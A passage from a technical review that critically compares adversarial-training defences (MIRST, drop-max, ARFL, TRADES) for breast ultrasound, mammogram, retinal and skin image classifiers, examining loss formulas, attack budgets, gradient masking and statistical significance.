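1. Take a batch of N photographs and make a randomly altered version of each, for example by cropping it or changing its colours.
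2. Let the network turn all 2N images into lists of numbers.
3. Reward the network when the two versions of a photograph have similar lists, and penalise it when different photographs do.

For image i and its partner j, the loss is

−ln[ exp(s_ij/τ) / Σ_k exp(s_ik/τ) ]

where s is the similarity of two lists, from −1 to 1, τ is a constant, and the sum covers every image in the batch except i itself. Suppose τ is 0.5, the partner's similarity is 0.8, and two other images have similarities of 0.1 and −0.2. The loss is then 0.32. If the partner's similarity were only 0.1, the loss would be 0.94.

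The table gives F1 scores on breast ultrasound after each kind of pretraining. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and combines sensitivity (the share of cancers the model detects) with precision (the share of its cancer predictions that are correct). "Mixed" means mixed adversarial training, which Sun and colleagues call robust self-training.

| Training | Pretraining | No attack | PGD | Carlini-Wagner |
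|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Labels | 0.757 | 0.496 | 0.482 |
| Mixed | SimCLR | 0.802 | 0.425 | 0.467 |
| MIRST | Labels | 0.748 | 0.516 | 0.498 |
| MIRST | SimCLR | 0.830 | 0.544 | 0.512 |

SimCLR pretraining improved both methods on clean images and under FGSM, where mixed training's score rose from 0.519 to 0.620. Under PGD and Carlini-Wagner, it improved MIRST but made mixed training worse. MIRST's lead under PGD grew from 0.020 with ordinary pretraining to 0.119 with SimCLR, mostly because mixed training's score fell. The 0.020 lead could be due to chance, because the test images included 464 cancers, which gives a sensitivity near 50% a standard error of about 0.023.

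### Results on breast ultrasound

Sun and colleagues combined two public datasets, giving 1,190 images, 726 of benign tumours and 464 of malignant ones. They split the images into five parts and tested on each part in turn after training on the other four. Every attack had a budget of 5/255. The table gives average F1 scores with SimCLR pretraining.

| Training | No attack | FGSM | PGD | Carlini-Wagner |
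|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.831 | 0.231 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| PGD adversarial | 0.489 | 0.253 | 0.096 | 0.479 |
| TRADES | 0.822 | 0.576 | 0.366 | 0.458 |
| Mixed | 0.802 | 0.620 | 0.425 | 0.467 |
| Mixed, with drop-max | 0.825 | 0.641 | 0.580 | 0.740 |
| MIRST | 0.830 | 0.640 | 0.544 | 0.512 |
| MIRST, with drop-max | 0.823 | 0.655 | 0.586 | 0.734 |

On clean images, MIRST with drop-max performed almost as well as ordinary training. Under PGD, it detected about 272 of the 464 cancers (a sensitivity of 58.7%), compared with about 195 for mixed training and 176 for TRADES.

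Drop-max accounts for most of the final gain. Adding it to mixed training raised the F1 score under PGD from 0.425 to 0.580, and then adding the extra copies raised it only to 0.586. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, the extra copies slightly lowered the score, from 0.740 to 0.734. Both of these small differences could easily be due to chance. Without drop-max, the extra copies raised the score under PGD from 0.425 to 0.544, so the two changes seem to provide some of the same benefit. A hospital that trusted these results could use mixed training with drop-max and avoid the added computation of training on extra copies.

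The scores under attack are still low. A model that called every tumour malignant would have an F1 score of 0.561 with or without an attack. MIRST alone does worse than that under PGD, and MIRST with drop-max does only slightly better.

Some competing methods probably performed below their potential. PGD adversarial training scored 0.096 under PGD, far below mixed training, although training only on altered images usually gives more protection. Its score of 0.489 on clean images also suggests that the network learned the task badly. Sun and colleagues set the TRADES penalty weight to 1, the lowest value its inventors recommend. A larger weight improved accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 and might have narrowed the gap here too.

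Two other defences did no better. Gradient regularisation, which penalises steep slopes in the loss, scored zero under both PGD and Carlini-Wagner. Training with locally linear regularisation, which encourages the loss to be roughly linear around each image, never converged.

The ultrasound attacks also cover only small changes to many pixels. *One Pixel Can Change the Diagnosis* tested large changes to a single pixel, using an undefended ResNet-50 and one of the same two datasets. An attack on one pixel reversed 17 correct diagnoses, and turning one pixel black to imitate a scanner fault reversed 29. Sun and colleagues didn't test MIRST or drop-max against such changes.

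### How far the attacks could move a pixel

The budget of 5/255 lets each pixel change by up to 0.0196. PGD took 20 steps of 0.001, just enough to reach that limit from the original image. The Carlini-Wagner attack took only ten steps of the same size, so from the original image it could change a pixel by at most 0.010, about half the budget. The paper doesn't say how the test attacks started. With a random start, a pixel might need 40 steps to move from one end of its allowed range to the other, more than either attack took.

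The short reach could explain why Carlini-Wagner did less damage to the models with drop-max than one-step FGSM, which moves every pixel by the full budget. With two diagnoses, Carlini-Wagner and PGD should take the same steps in exact arithmetic, so the Carlini-Wagner result should resemble a PGD run stopped halfway. The Carlini-Wagner score of 0.734 is therefore weak evidence of robustness at 5/255, and the PGD score of 0.586 is a better guide.

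Against MIRST without drop-max, however, Carlini-Wagner did more damage than PGD, leaving 0.512 compared with 0.544. The two attacks must have differed in something besides reach, such as their starting points or the details of the code.

### Whether drop-max hides harmful changes

Drop-max improved mixed training's score by 0.021 under FGSM (which takes one large step), 0.155 under PGD, and 0.273 under Carlini-Wagner (which takes a few small steps). This pattern could mean that the network is truly more robust, or that drop-max slows down attacks that take small steps, which is a mild form of gradient masking.

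Such a slowdown could arise because the gradient passes through only one value in each window. Suppose the two largest values are 0.9 and 0.7, and the attacker wants to raise the output. PGD raises the 0.7 until it passes 0.9. The output then stays at 0.9 until the attack also raises the other value, so the gradient switches between the two and the attack uses up steps. Max pooling causes a similar delay when the attacker wants to lower the output, because each time the largest value falls, another takes its place. Whether the delay occurs therefore depends on the network, and measuring it requires a test.

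A related layer, k-winners-take-all, masks gradients by design. It keeps the k largest values in a whole layer and sets the rest to zero. When a value falls out of the top k, it jumps to zero and the value that replaces it jumps up from zero, so small changes to the image make the predictions change abruptly and the gradient becomes useless. Drop-max is less suspect, because its output changes smoothly when values swap places.

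In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke k-winners-take-all and 12 other published defences. Almost all of the original papers included attacks adapted to the defence, but many reused an attack designed for an earlier defence without changing it. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that this kind of test cannot be automated. They also found that many defences combined with adversarial training were *less* robust than adversarial training alone, because the training attack had failed to find the harmful changes. The same could happen with drop-max, since any delay would also weaken the PGD images used in training.

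The most direct test keeps drop-max for computing the diagnosis but uses average pooling for computing the gradient, so the attack receives information about every value in the window. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* notes that this kind of replacement can help even when a layer already has a gradient, though the attack may need more steps. Using average pooling for the diagnosis as well would make the attack much weaker.

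Suppose this attack were run for several hundred steps from several starting points. If it cut the F1 score of mixed training with drop-max from 0.580 to near 0.425, most of the apparent gain would be masking. A score that stayed near 0.580 would be good evidence that drop-max removes harmful changes. A simpler check is to try 100,000 random changes to each image, which shouldn't succeed where PGD fails. Sun and colleagues report neither test.

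Later dissertation research at the University of Idaho, where Sun and colleagues developed MIRST, continued the work on pooling layers, pretrained weights and robust self-training for breast ultrasound. An undergraduate project there, *Lance and Shield* (2025), aimed to test MIRST against three attacks that use only the model's final diagnosis. Its results were still in progress in July 2025. Gradient masking doesn't affect these attacks because they don't use gradients, so running them on models with and without drop-max would be a useful check for masking. But they are much weaker than a white-box attack, and a model that survived them could still fail against an attack adapted to drop-max.

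## ARFL, which regularises the features themselves

Adversarially robust feature learning (ARFL) adds a term to mixed adversarial training that acts on the network's internal feature maps instead of its predictions. Hao and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh developed it for diagnosing breast cancer from mammograms, and described it in a 2024 preprint and a 2025 conference paper. They want the network to rely on features that are closely linked to the true diagnosis in both clean and altered images, so it can resist attacks without losing accuracy on clean ones. But their formula doesn't measure that link, so it's unclear why the method would work.

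### The regulariser and the full loss

A network that trains on both clean and altered images has to fit two kinds of data at once. Hao and colleagues are concerned that it will pick up spurious features, meaning patterns with little real connection to the diagnosis. They start from the definition of a useful feature by Ilyas and colleagues, which multiplies the feature by the label and averages over all images. Their own measure, which they call the robust loss, is

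L_robust(x, y) = −(average over all positions i, j of σ(|f_ij(x) × y|))

Here f_ij(x) is the value at row i and column j of a feature map from the last convolutional layer, and y is the label, +1 or −1. The sigmoid function σ(a) = 1/(1 + exp(−a)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, which limits the influence of extreme values. The absolute value makes a feature count whether it rises or falls with disease. Hao and colleagues use the last convolutional layer because features near the output contain more high-level information.

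The full loss adds this term to the cross-entropy L for both kinds of image:

r × [L(x, y) + λ × L_robust(x, y)] + (1 − r) × [L(x + δ, y) + λ × L_robust(x + δ, y)]

where δ is the change made by PGD, r is the share of clean images and λ is the weight of the new term, which is 10 in the mammogram experiments. The main version sets r to 0.5.

### Why the label drops out

Because y is either +1 or −1, |f × y| equals |f| for every patient. A feature value of 2 contributes σ(2) = 0.88 whether or not the woman has cancer. As printed, the robust loss therefore does not depend on the diagnosis and rewards large activations (the values in the feature map).

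Ilyas and colleagues avoid this problem by averaging the products over many patients, so a feature with the same value in ill and healthy patients scores zero. The table compares two made-up features in a group where half the patients are ill.

| Feature | Value if ill | Value if healthy | Average of label × feature | ARFL's average of σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | −1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| B | +3 | +3 | 0 | 0.95 |

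ARFL rewards feature B more than feature A, even though A separates the two groups perfectly and B is useless. Ilyas and colleagues also scale every feature to the same variance, which stops a feature from scoring well just by being large, but ARFL does not. A formula closer to ARFL's stated aim would scale the features, average the products over a batch of patients, and only then take the absolute value.

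The reward is large compared with the diagnostic part of the loss. If every value in the map rises from 0 to 3, the average of σ rises from 0.50 to 0.95, and with λ at 10 the loss falls by about 4.5. A network that gives both diagnoses a probability of 50% has a cross-entropy of 0.69, so even perfect diagnosis would lower the loss by less than a sixth as much. But the reward soon levels off. Raising the values from 3 to 6 lowers the loss by only another 0.45, and raising them further has almost no effect. The term therefore probably matters most early in training, then stays nearly constant while the network learns from the cross-entropy.

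Rescaling a network's weights can even increase part of the reward without changing any diagnosis. Suppose the weights and biases of the last convolutional layer are multiplied by ten, and the weights of the next layer are divided by ten. Every positive activation from the convolutional layer is then ten times larger, but the final scores stay the same because the two changes cancel.

The strength of the term is also unclear, because the formula covers only positions within one feature map, and VGG16, the network in the mammogram experiments, has 512 maps in its last convolutional layer. The figures above hold if the code averages over the maps, but the term is 512 times stronger if the code adds them up. The term also depends on when the code reads the values. If it reads them before the network replaces negative numbers with zero, a value of −3 counts as much as +3, even though the next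 step erases it.

A small difference in the code could make the robust loss depend on the diagnosis. Software for binary cross-entropy usually takes labels of 0 and 1 instead of −1 and +1. If the experiments also used those labels in the robust loss, the product would be zero for every healthy woman, and the term would reward large activations only in images of cancer. That would be a reasonable way to make the network respond strongly to disease. The 2025 paper names a public GitHub repository for the code, where the labels could be checked.

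### A sign that changed between versions

The full loss above comes from the 2025 paper. In the 2024 preprint, Hao and colleagues subtract λ × L_robust for the altered images instead of adding it. L_robust is negative, so subtracting it penalises large activations on altered images, while the other half of the formula still rewards them on clean images.

When r is 0.5, the penalty and the reward nearly cancel. Suppose the cross-entropy is 0.60 on clean images and 0.80 on altered ones, and neither value changes as the activations grow. The table gives the full loss before and after that growth.

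| Average of σ | 2025 formula | 2024 formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 clean, 0.72 altered | −6.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.95 on both | −8.8 | 0.7 |

Larger activations lower the loss a lot in the 2025 formula but hardly at all in the 2024 one. The 2024 loss instead falls when the network responds more strongly to clean images than to altered ones, which is odd for a method meant to find features common to both.

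Both versions report identical scores on the mammograms, so at most one of their formulas describes the experiments. The minus sign in the preprint is probably a misprint, since adding the term fits everything else Hao and colleagues write about it.

### A test on two half-circles

The preprint also includes a small artificial test that the 2025 paper omits. In the two-moon dataset, points on a plane form two interlocking half-circles, and the network has to tell which half-circle each point belongs to. Hao and colleagues trained the network on 10,000 points and tested it on 1,000, with random noise added to the points. The network had two hidden layers of ten units each, and they applied ARFL to the second with λ = 0.5.

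The attack was the one-step FGSM, with a budget of 0.05 in training and 0.2 in testing. The table gives average accuracy in per cent over five runs with different random seeds, and standard deviations are in brackets.

| Training | No attack | FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 (0.4) | 71.4 (1.8) |
| Ordinary + ARFL | 93.8 (2.5) | 73.0 (2.1) |
| Adversarial | 84.4 (3.4) | 81.8 (2.3) |
| Adversarial + ARFL | 84.8 (4.3) | 81.8 (0.8) |
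| Mixed | 95.8 (1.2) | 72.6 (1.2) |
| Mixed + ARFL | 96.0 (0.9) | 79.6 (5.3) |

ARFL raised the adversarial accuracy of mixed training by 7.0 points without reducing clean accuracy, and made little difference to the other two kinds of training. In plots, the decision boundary changes from an L shape to an S shape, which follows the half-circles more closely. TRADES reached 95.6% clean accuracy and 77.2% adversarial accuracy. ARFL's adversarial accuracy was higher, but by less than the standard deviation across its runs.

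FGSM is a weak attack, and a much better test would have been easy here because each point has only two coordinates. A 41 by 41 grid covers the whole budget in steps of 0.01, so trying all 1,681 positions for each point would give almost the exact worst-case accuracy.

### The mammogram experiments

Hao and colleagues then tested ARFL on two collections of mammograms. One came from their own hospital system, the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center (UPMC), which the preprint calls "Institution A". The other is the public Chinese Mammography Database (CMMD). Biopsies determined which patients had cancer.

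| Dataset | Patients | With cancer | Images | Scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPMC | 1,284 | 366 | 4,346 | Hologic Lorad Selenia |
| CMMD | 1,775 | 1,310 | 5,202 | GE Senographe DS |

About 29% of the UPMC patients and 74% of the CMMD patients had cancer. Both rates are far higher than in ordinary screening, so the results apply more to women whose scans already looked suspicious than to the general population.

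The network was VGG16, pretrained on everyday photographs. It has 13 convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. Training adjusted only the last convolutional layer and the fully connected layers, which limited what any of the defences could achieve. The first 12 layers passed on perturbations just as they would in an undefended network, so only the last four could be trained to counter them.

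Hao and colleagues trained each model for 100 epochs and used five-fold cross-validation. In each round, they used 70% of the data for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. PGD took seven steps, with a budget of 0.01 in training and 0.0001 in testing.

### Results with and without ARFL

The table gives the average AUC in per cent over the five rounds, with standard deviations in brackets.

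| Training | UPMC, clean | UPMC, attacked | CMMD, clean | CMMD, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.2 (1.1) | 58.8 (1.4) | 64.9 (4.2) | 41.5 (3.7) |
| Ordinary + ARFL | 70.0 (1.9) | 58.3 (3.5) | 64.9 (4.4) | 41.5 (4.2) |
| PGD adversarial | 61.7 (4.0) | 56.9 (5.3) | 45.5 (4.6) | 43.7 (4.7) |
| PGD adversarial + ARFL | 62.5 (4.3) | 59.2 (4.0) | 48.6 (4.5) | 45.7 (4.7) |
| Mixed | 65.7 (5.9) | 59.6 (9.4) | 67.8 (3.3) | 66.3 (3.3) |
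| Mixed + ARFL | 69.3 (2.3) | 67.8 (2.4) | 68.8 (3.3) | 67.3 (3.4) |

Mixed training with ARFL did best under attack on both datasets, and its clean AUC roughly matched or exceeded that of ordinary training. It also scored higher than the three rival defences in the same papers. But ARFL itself helped much more on UPMC than on CMMD. On UPMC it added 3.6 points to the clean AUC of mixed training and 8.2 to the adversarial AUC, while on CMMD it added 1.0 to each. Mixed training without ARFL had already raised CMMD's adversarial AUC from 41.5% to 66.3%.

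The 8.2-point gain on UPMC may come from one or two failed runs in the five rounds without ARFL. The standard deviation across those rounds was 9.4 points, far larger than for most of the other methods. Four rounds at 64.3% and one at 40.8%, for example, would produce the reported average and standard deviation, and ARFL's advantage in a typical round would then be only about 3.5 points. Avoiding failed runs is still a benefit, but a hospital could also catch them by checking each model on validation images and retraining the bad ones.

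Hao and colleagues report only one significance test, which compares mixed training plus ARFL with PGD adversarial training plus ARFL. Both sides use ARFL, so the test measures the effect of mixing in clean images. If the rounds are treated as independent, the standard deviations allow a rough test of adding ARFL to mixed training. On UPMC, the adversarial gain is about 1.9 standard errors and the clean gain about 1.3. On CMMD, both gains are about half a standard error. Comparing the two methods round by round would be more sensitive, but neither version of the paper gives the results of each round.

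ARFL scored lower when the team presented it at the 2023 meeting of the Radiological Society of North America. Carey's *New AI training strategies stiffen defense against adversarial attacks* reports scores of 68.3% on clean UPMC images and 63.7% under attack. The February 2024 preprint gives 69.3% and 67.8%, while every other score that appears in both sources is unchanged. ARFL's gain over mixed training under attack therefore doubled from 4.1 to 8.2 points. Further tuning of ARFL might explain this, but the preprint doesn't mention the earlier figures.

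### The failure of training on altered images alone

PGD adversarial training gave a clean AUC of 45.5% on CMMD, which is worse than guessing. Hao and colleagues' figures show that it lowered the adversarial AUC on UPMC from 58.8% to 56.9% and raised it on CMMD from 41.5% to 43.7%, but their text says that it raised the adversarial AUC on UPMC and failed to raise it on CMMD.

They suggest that the datasets are too small for adversarial training, citing Clarysse and colleagues. That could be part of the reason, and so could the choice of budgets. The networks trained only on images with changes of up to 0.01, while the changes in the test were a hundred times smaller. The attacked test images were therefore practically clean, and these networks had never trained on clean images. Mixed training included clean images, which may be why it did so much better on CMMD in both columns.

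The altered images might also have revealed the diagnosis. Carey describes such a leak in a separate experiment by the same team, which used a generative network to insert cancer-like or healthy-looking features into mammograms. A model trained on those images reached an AUC of 99.9% on other altered images but only 41.2% on clean ones, because it had learned to predict the diagnosis from the alterations. PGD also uses the true label to choose its changes, so a similar leak is possible in principle. Testing the PGD-trained models at 0.01 would help to settle this, since a leak would produce a suspiciously high AUC.

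### Possible reasons for the gain

Neither version of the paper tests why ARFL helps, so any explanation is an inference. If the printed formula is right, the explanation has to involve large activations rather than the features' relationship to the diagnosis.

The term may help by making training more reliable. The gradient for a weight is proportional to the activation it multiplies, so larger activations let the fully connected layers learn faster. This could keep some runs from stalling, which fits the drop in UPMC's standard deviation from 9.4 to 2.4 points. Mixed training was already stable on CMMD, so the term would have little to improve there. If this explanation is correct, a higher learning rate or a batch normalisation layer might work as well as ARFL.

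Gradient masking may also account for some of the measured robustness. Larger activations can widen the gaps between the scores and so make the probabilities more extreme, and PGD with cross-entropy stalls when the probability of the true diagnosis is almost exactly 1. Masking can't explain the higher clean AUC on UPMC. Running PGD with the Carlini-Wagner loss would be a quick way to check whether masking plays any part, but Hao and colleagues tested the mammogram models only with PGD and name other attacks as future work.

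A simple experiment could separate the effect of the diagnosis from the effect of size. It would compare ARFL as printed with a version that uses the scaled, batch-averaged product, and with one that uses random labels. If random labels worked equally well, the method would owe nothing to the diagnosis. (With labels of +1 and −1, the printed formula guarantees this result.)

### The test budget of 0.0001

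The mammogram tests used an extremely small attack budget of 0.0001. Neither version of the paper gives the brightness scale. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, this budget is about 0.03 of a grey level in an 8-bit image and 0.4 of a level in a 12-bit one. On a scale from 0 to 255, the change would be even smaller.

Either way, saving the altered image as an 8-bit or 12-bit file would erase the attack. A 16-bit file has 65,535 steps between black and white and could store the change, which is about seven steps per pixel. *The Chinese Mammography Database (CMMD)* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports that the CMMD images were TIFF files before their conversion to DICOM, the standard format for medical scans. Both formats can hold 16 bits per pixel, so the attack could survive in a file if the hospital's software kept that precision throughout. Otherwise, the attacker would have to feed numbers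 directly into the network.

In the preprint, Hao and colleagues write that they wanted to imitate real attacks, which must be too small for people to notice. But an attack can be much larger than 0.0001 and still be invisible. In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Deep Learning Models for Oncologic Images*, Joel, Umrao and colleagues (2021) found that invisible attacks lowered a mammogram classifier's accuracy, originally 76.4%, by up to 52.9 points. Adversarial training restored up to 35.7 points, but it helped less against stronger attacks. The attack that reduced accuracy on mammograms to 23.9% in *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* had 40 times the budget of the ARFL tests.

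The ordinary CMMD model's AUC fell by 23 points, which is surprising for such a tiny change. In the linear example with 50,176 pixels at the start of the report, a budget of 0.0001 would move the score by only 0.05. The AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients, so a small shift can lower it sharply when the model gives nearly everyone the same probability. If almost all the probabilities lie between 70% and 71%, a shift of one point is enough to reverse the ranking, though few diagnoses would change at a threshold of 50%. Reporting sensitivity at a fixed threshold as well would show whether the attack made the models miss more cancers.

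The main gap is that nobody knows how the ARFL models perform at 1/255 or at their training budget of 0.01. At the test budget, the attack lowered the AUC of mixed training with ARFL by 1.5 points on both datasets. If the scores of ill and healthy patients follow bell curves of equal width, and the attack's effect grows in proportion to its budget, the AUC would fall to 50% at roughly 12 times the test budget, or a third of a grey level, and to about 13% at one full grey level.

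The real figures may well be better, because the models were trained on changes of up to 0.01 and their sensitivity may level off. They could also be worse if seven steps of PGD missed the most harmful changes. Running the same attack at 0.001, 0.004 and 0.01 would show, without any new training, whether ARFL protects against the attacks studied in the rest of the medical literature.

### Tests of the mixing ratio, λ and the training budget

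Hao and colleagues varied three settings to see how much their results depended on them.

They tried mixing ratios (the share of training images that are clean) of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The best ratio was 0.5 on UPMC and 0.75 on CMMD. They reported results at 0.5 for both datasets to match earlier studies, so ARFL's CMMD scores could have been somewhat higher. The small attack budget used in testing probably favours clean images, because a model that does well on clean images will usually also do well on attacked images that are almost identical to them. The best ratio might be lower against an attack with a budget of 0.01.

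The preprint reports mixed training with values of λ from 0.1 to 100. The AUC rose as λ increased to 10, then fell. At 0.1, the term can lower the loss by at most 0.05, so that setting is close to mixed training without ARFL. The preprint describes these figures as test AUCs on UPMC, which suggests that the same images were used to choose λ and to measure the final result. Choosing a setting this way makes the result look better than it would on new patients. ARFL gained only one point on the CMMD images, which are the fairer check because they were not used to test λ.

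The training budget ranged from 0.005 to 0.1. Both the clean and the adversarial AUC rose as the budget increased to 0.01, then levelled off. A budget of 0.1 allows changes of about 25 grey levels. Training with changes that large would normally damage clean performance, as too large a budget did in the lung CT experiment.

The flat curve might come from the attack's step size, which neither version of the paper gives. If each of the seven steps was 0.002, PGD could move a pixel by at most 0.014 from the original image, whatever the stated budget. Every budget above 0.014 would then produce the same training images and about the same AUC. If the step size instead grew with the budget, the flat curve would mean that ARFL tolerates strong training attacks unusually well.

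### Saliency maps

Hao and colleagues also compared saliency maps of a few example mammograms for mixed training with and without ARFL. The maps with ARFL had more regions of sharp contrast, which the researchers take as a sign that the network had learned more features that help separate cancer from healthy tissue.

The maps don't fully support that conclusion. If the network is sensitive in more places, an attacker may also have more openings. The colour scale is also rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If this is done separately for each map, a map with one very bright spot looks dark everywhere else, while a map with evenly spread gradients seems full of detail. Most of the examples are clean images, so they show little about how the network behaves under attack.

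Radiologists did not rate the maps either, although they did for Han and colleagues. Since biopsies had confirmed the cancers, a radiologist could outline each tumour, and the share of the gradient inside the outline would show whether ARFL makes the network rely on the tumour. Repeating the measurement on attacked images would show whether the network still relies on the tumour under attack.

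## How the methods compare on the same data

Hao and colleagues ran the only known direct comparison of ARFL, TRADES and MIRST when they tested ARFL on mammograms. A larger benchmark by Dong and colleagues covers TRADES and four other kinds of adversarial training, but not ARFL or MIRST.

### ARFL against its rivals on mammograms

The table gives the average AUC in per cent over five rounds of cross-validation, with standard deviations in brackets. "ARFL" means mixed adversarial training with the ARFL term. Separate normalisation uses one set of batch normalisation layers for clean images and another for altered ones.

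| Training | UPMC, clean | UPMC, attacked | CMMD, clean | CMMD, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 65.7 (5.9) | 59.6 (9.4) | 67.8 (3.3) | 66.3 (3.3) |
| ARFL | 69.3 (2.3) | 67.8 (2.4) | 68.8 (3.3) | 67.3 (3.4) |
| TRADES | 63.7 (3.5) | 63.2 (3.5) | 64.8 (5.0) | 61.9 (5.1) |
| MIRST | 63.0 (1.9) | 63.6 (1.7) | 64.4 (2.6) | 64.8 (2.8) |
| Separate normalisation | 54.1 (8.5) | 54.7 (9.0) | 54.7 (6.9) | 55.5 (2.7) |

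ARFL scored highest in every column. Hao and colleagues did not test whether its lead over the other methods could be due to chance, since their only significance test compares two versions of ARFL. The standard deviations allow a rough estimate, so the next table gives ARFL's lead in points and, in brackets, in standard errors.

| ARFL's lead over | UPMC, clean | UPMC, attacked | CMMD, clean | CMMD, attacked |
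|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 5.6 (3.0) | 4.6 (2.4) | 4.0 (1.5) | 5.4 (2.0) |
| MIRST | 6.3 (4.7) | 4.2 (3.2) | 4.4 (2.3) | 2.5 (1.3) |

The lead is probably real on UPMC but less certain on CMMD. These estimates treat the five rounds as independent, but any two rounds share most of their training images, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger.

On CMMD, most of the lead over TRADES and MIRST comes from mixed training rather than ARFL. Mixed training alone beat TRADES by 3.0 points on clean images and 4.4 under attack, and beat MIRST by 3.4 and 1.5. Adding ARFL raised each score by one point. MIRST's lower scores are odd because, without its drop-max layer, it differs from mixed training mainly in using four altered copies of each image instead of one. The 3.4-point gap on clean images is about 1.8 standard errors, so it may be chance.

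The attack hardly affected any of these models, since its perturbation budget was only 0.0001. ARFL lost 1.5 points on both datasets, and TRADES lost 0.5 on UPMC and 2.9 on CMMD. MIRST's AUC rose under attack, by 0.6 points on UPMC and 0.4 on CMMD. A working attack can't raise AUC, so either MIRST had almost no weakness for the attack to exploit, or the scores vary slightly between test runs for some other reason.

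ARFL therefore scores higher under attack because its clean AUC is higher, not because the attack lowers its AUC less. If ARFL kept losing 1.5 AUC points for each 0.0001 of attack budget and MIRST lost none, MIRST would overtake ARFL at a budget of about 0.0004 on UPMC and 0.0003 on CMMD, roughly a tenth of a grey level. The actual trends are probably less simple, but the ranking at 0.0001 is poor evidence of which model would do better against a change of one full grey level.

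### Why separate normalisation did so badly

With separate normalisation, the AUC was only 4 to 6 points above guessing. Han and colleagues had found that the same method did not significantly reduce clean AUC on X-rays, knee MRI and lung CT. Hao and colleagues attribute the low AUC to the difficulty of choosing which set of normalisation layers to use for a test image.

The network may also have been a poor fit for separate normalisation. Standard VGG16 has no batch normalisation layers, so the researchers must have added them or used a variant. The preprint mentions a "customized design" for this method but doesn't describe it. New normalisation layers change the values that reach the later layers, and a mostly frozen network has little chance to adapt. Han and colleagues used a ResNet, which has batch normalisation throughout. The mammogram result is therefore weak evidence against separate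 normalisation in general.

### Settings that may have favoured ARFL

Hao and colleagues chose ARFL's weight λ by its test AUC on UPMC, but they describe no similar search for TRADES or MIRST. They also don't give the weight of the TRADES penalty, which had a large effect on CIFAR-10, or the weight of MIRST's altered copies. If only ARFL was tuned, the comparison partly reflects that tuning.

Training details could also matter. Hao and colleagues trained every model for 100 epochs and don't mention early stopping. Mouton and colleagues trained their TRADES networks using techniques including early stopping on attacked validation images, averaging the weights over the course of training, and label smoothing, which replaces the 100% target for the true diagnosis with a slightly lower one. Robust overfitting can affect some methods more than others, so training them all for the same number of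 epochs isn't necessarily fair.

MIRST almost certainly ran without its drop-max layer. Both ARFL papers call the method MIRST, Sun and colleagues' name for the version without that layer, and describe only its use of several perturbation strengths. There was also a practical reason to omit drop-max, which replaces the first max-pooling layer. In VGG16, that layer comes after the second of 13 convolutional layers. The next ten convolutional layers were frozen with weights learned from the largest value in each pooling window, but drop-max would have given them the second-largest.

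The SimCLR pretraining may also have been missing, since Hao and colleagues say only that VGG16 was pretrained on ImageNet. On ultrasound, MIRST without these two additions did little better than mixed training. The mammogram experiments therefore compare ARFL with the weakest form of MIRST.

Like the comparison by Hao and colleagues, the ultrasound comparison by Sun and colleagues favoured their own method. They report choosing the weights for TRADES and mixed training "by experiments", without listing the values they tried, and their TRADES model did far worse than MIRST under PGD. On the mammograms, TRADES and MIRST were within a point of each other in three of the four columns. The newest method won in both papers, which is common when a method's developers run the comparison.

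### The rivals on two half-circles

On the artificial two-moon data, MIRST reached 92.0% accuracy on clean points and 76.4% under FGSM, lower than TRADES and ARFL on both. The gap on clean points is clear, since MIRST's score had a standard deviation of 0.6 points. Under attack, ARFL led TRADES by only about 1.0 standard error and MIRST by about 1.3, because ARFL's scores varied widely between runs.

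This can't have been the full MIRST method either. The network had no pooling layers, so it couldn't use drop-max. The altered training points also came from FGSM, which takes a single step, while MIRST collects its copies from successive steps of PGD. Hao and colleagues may have used several FGSM budgets instead. They left out separate normalisation because it didn't suit such a simple network.

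The paper ranks the methods by the average of their clean and attacked scores, and ARFL comes first on all three datasets. That average treats the two scores as equally important, which would make sense if half of all images came from attackers. Even by this measure, ordinary training beat two of the defences on UPMC, averaging 64.0 against 63.4 for TRADES and 63.3 for MIRST. A hospital that expected few attacks would give the clean score much more weight, and the highest clean AUC on UPMC, 70.0%, came from ordinary training with the ARFL term.

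### Five defences on retinal and skin photographs

Dong and colleagues compared PGD adversarial training with TRADES, MART, MPAdvT and HAT. MART gives extra weight to misclassified images, MPAdvT varies the attack between batches, and HAT uses helper examples to keep the decision boundary close. The table shows the percentage accuracy under AutoAttack of an 18-layer ResNet on the two-class retinal task.

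| Training | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.3 | 12.8 | 3.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PGD | 58.8 | 57.5 | 55.2 | 52.3 | 42.1 |
| TRADES | 62.1 | 58.3 | 55.8 | 46.3 | 25.4 |
| MART | 55.0 | 54.6 | 54.6 | 52.5 | 49.2 |
| MPAdvT | 59.5 | 58.7 | 55.6 | 52.5 | 42.7 |
| HAT | 62.5 | 56.7 | 53.8 | 46.3 | 20.0 |

Of the five defences, HAT has the highest accuracy on clean images, MPAdvT at 1/255, TRADES at 2/255, and MART at 8/255. Many of these gaps are tiny. Each of the 240 test photographs accounts for 0.42 percentage points, and TRADES classified only two more correctly than PGD training at 1/255, though it classified 40 fewer at 8/255.

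The ranking changes with the budget because each score is the clean accuracy minus the share of photographs whose classification the attack turns from right to wrong. At 1/255, that share is 3.8 points for TRADES and 1.3 for PGD training, a difference too small to cancel the 3.3-point lead that TRADES has on clean photographs. At 8/255, the shares are 36.7 and 16.7, which puts PGD training ahead. As the budget grows, the ranking depends less on clean accuracy and more on stability under attack, so a study that tests only one budget can make either method look better.

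The pattern is similar for skin photographs. On the two-class task, HAT scored highest without an attack, at 68.6%, compared with 64.9% for ordinary training. It also led at 1/255 (63.2%) and 2/255 (57.6%). MART led at 4/255 with 49.7%, and MPAdvT led at 8/255 with 35.7%. At 8/255, HAT fell to 22.3% and TRADES was lowest at 18.9%.

### What a constant answer would score

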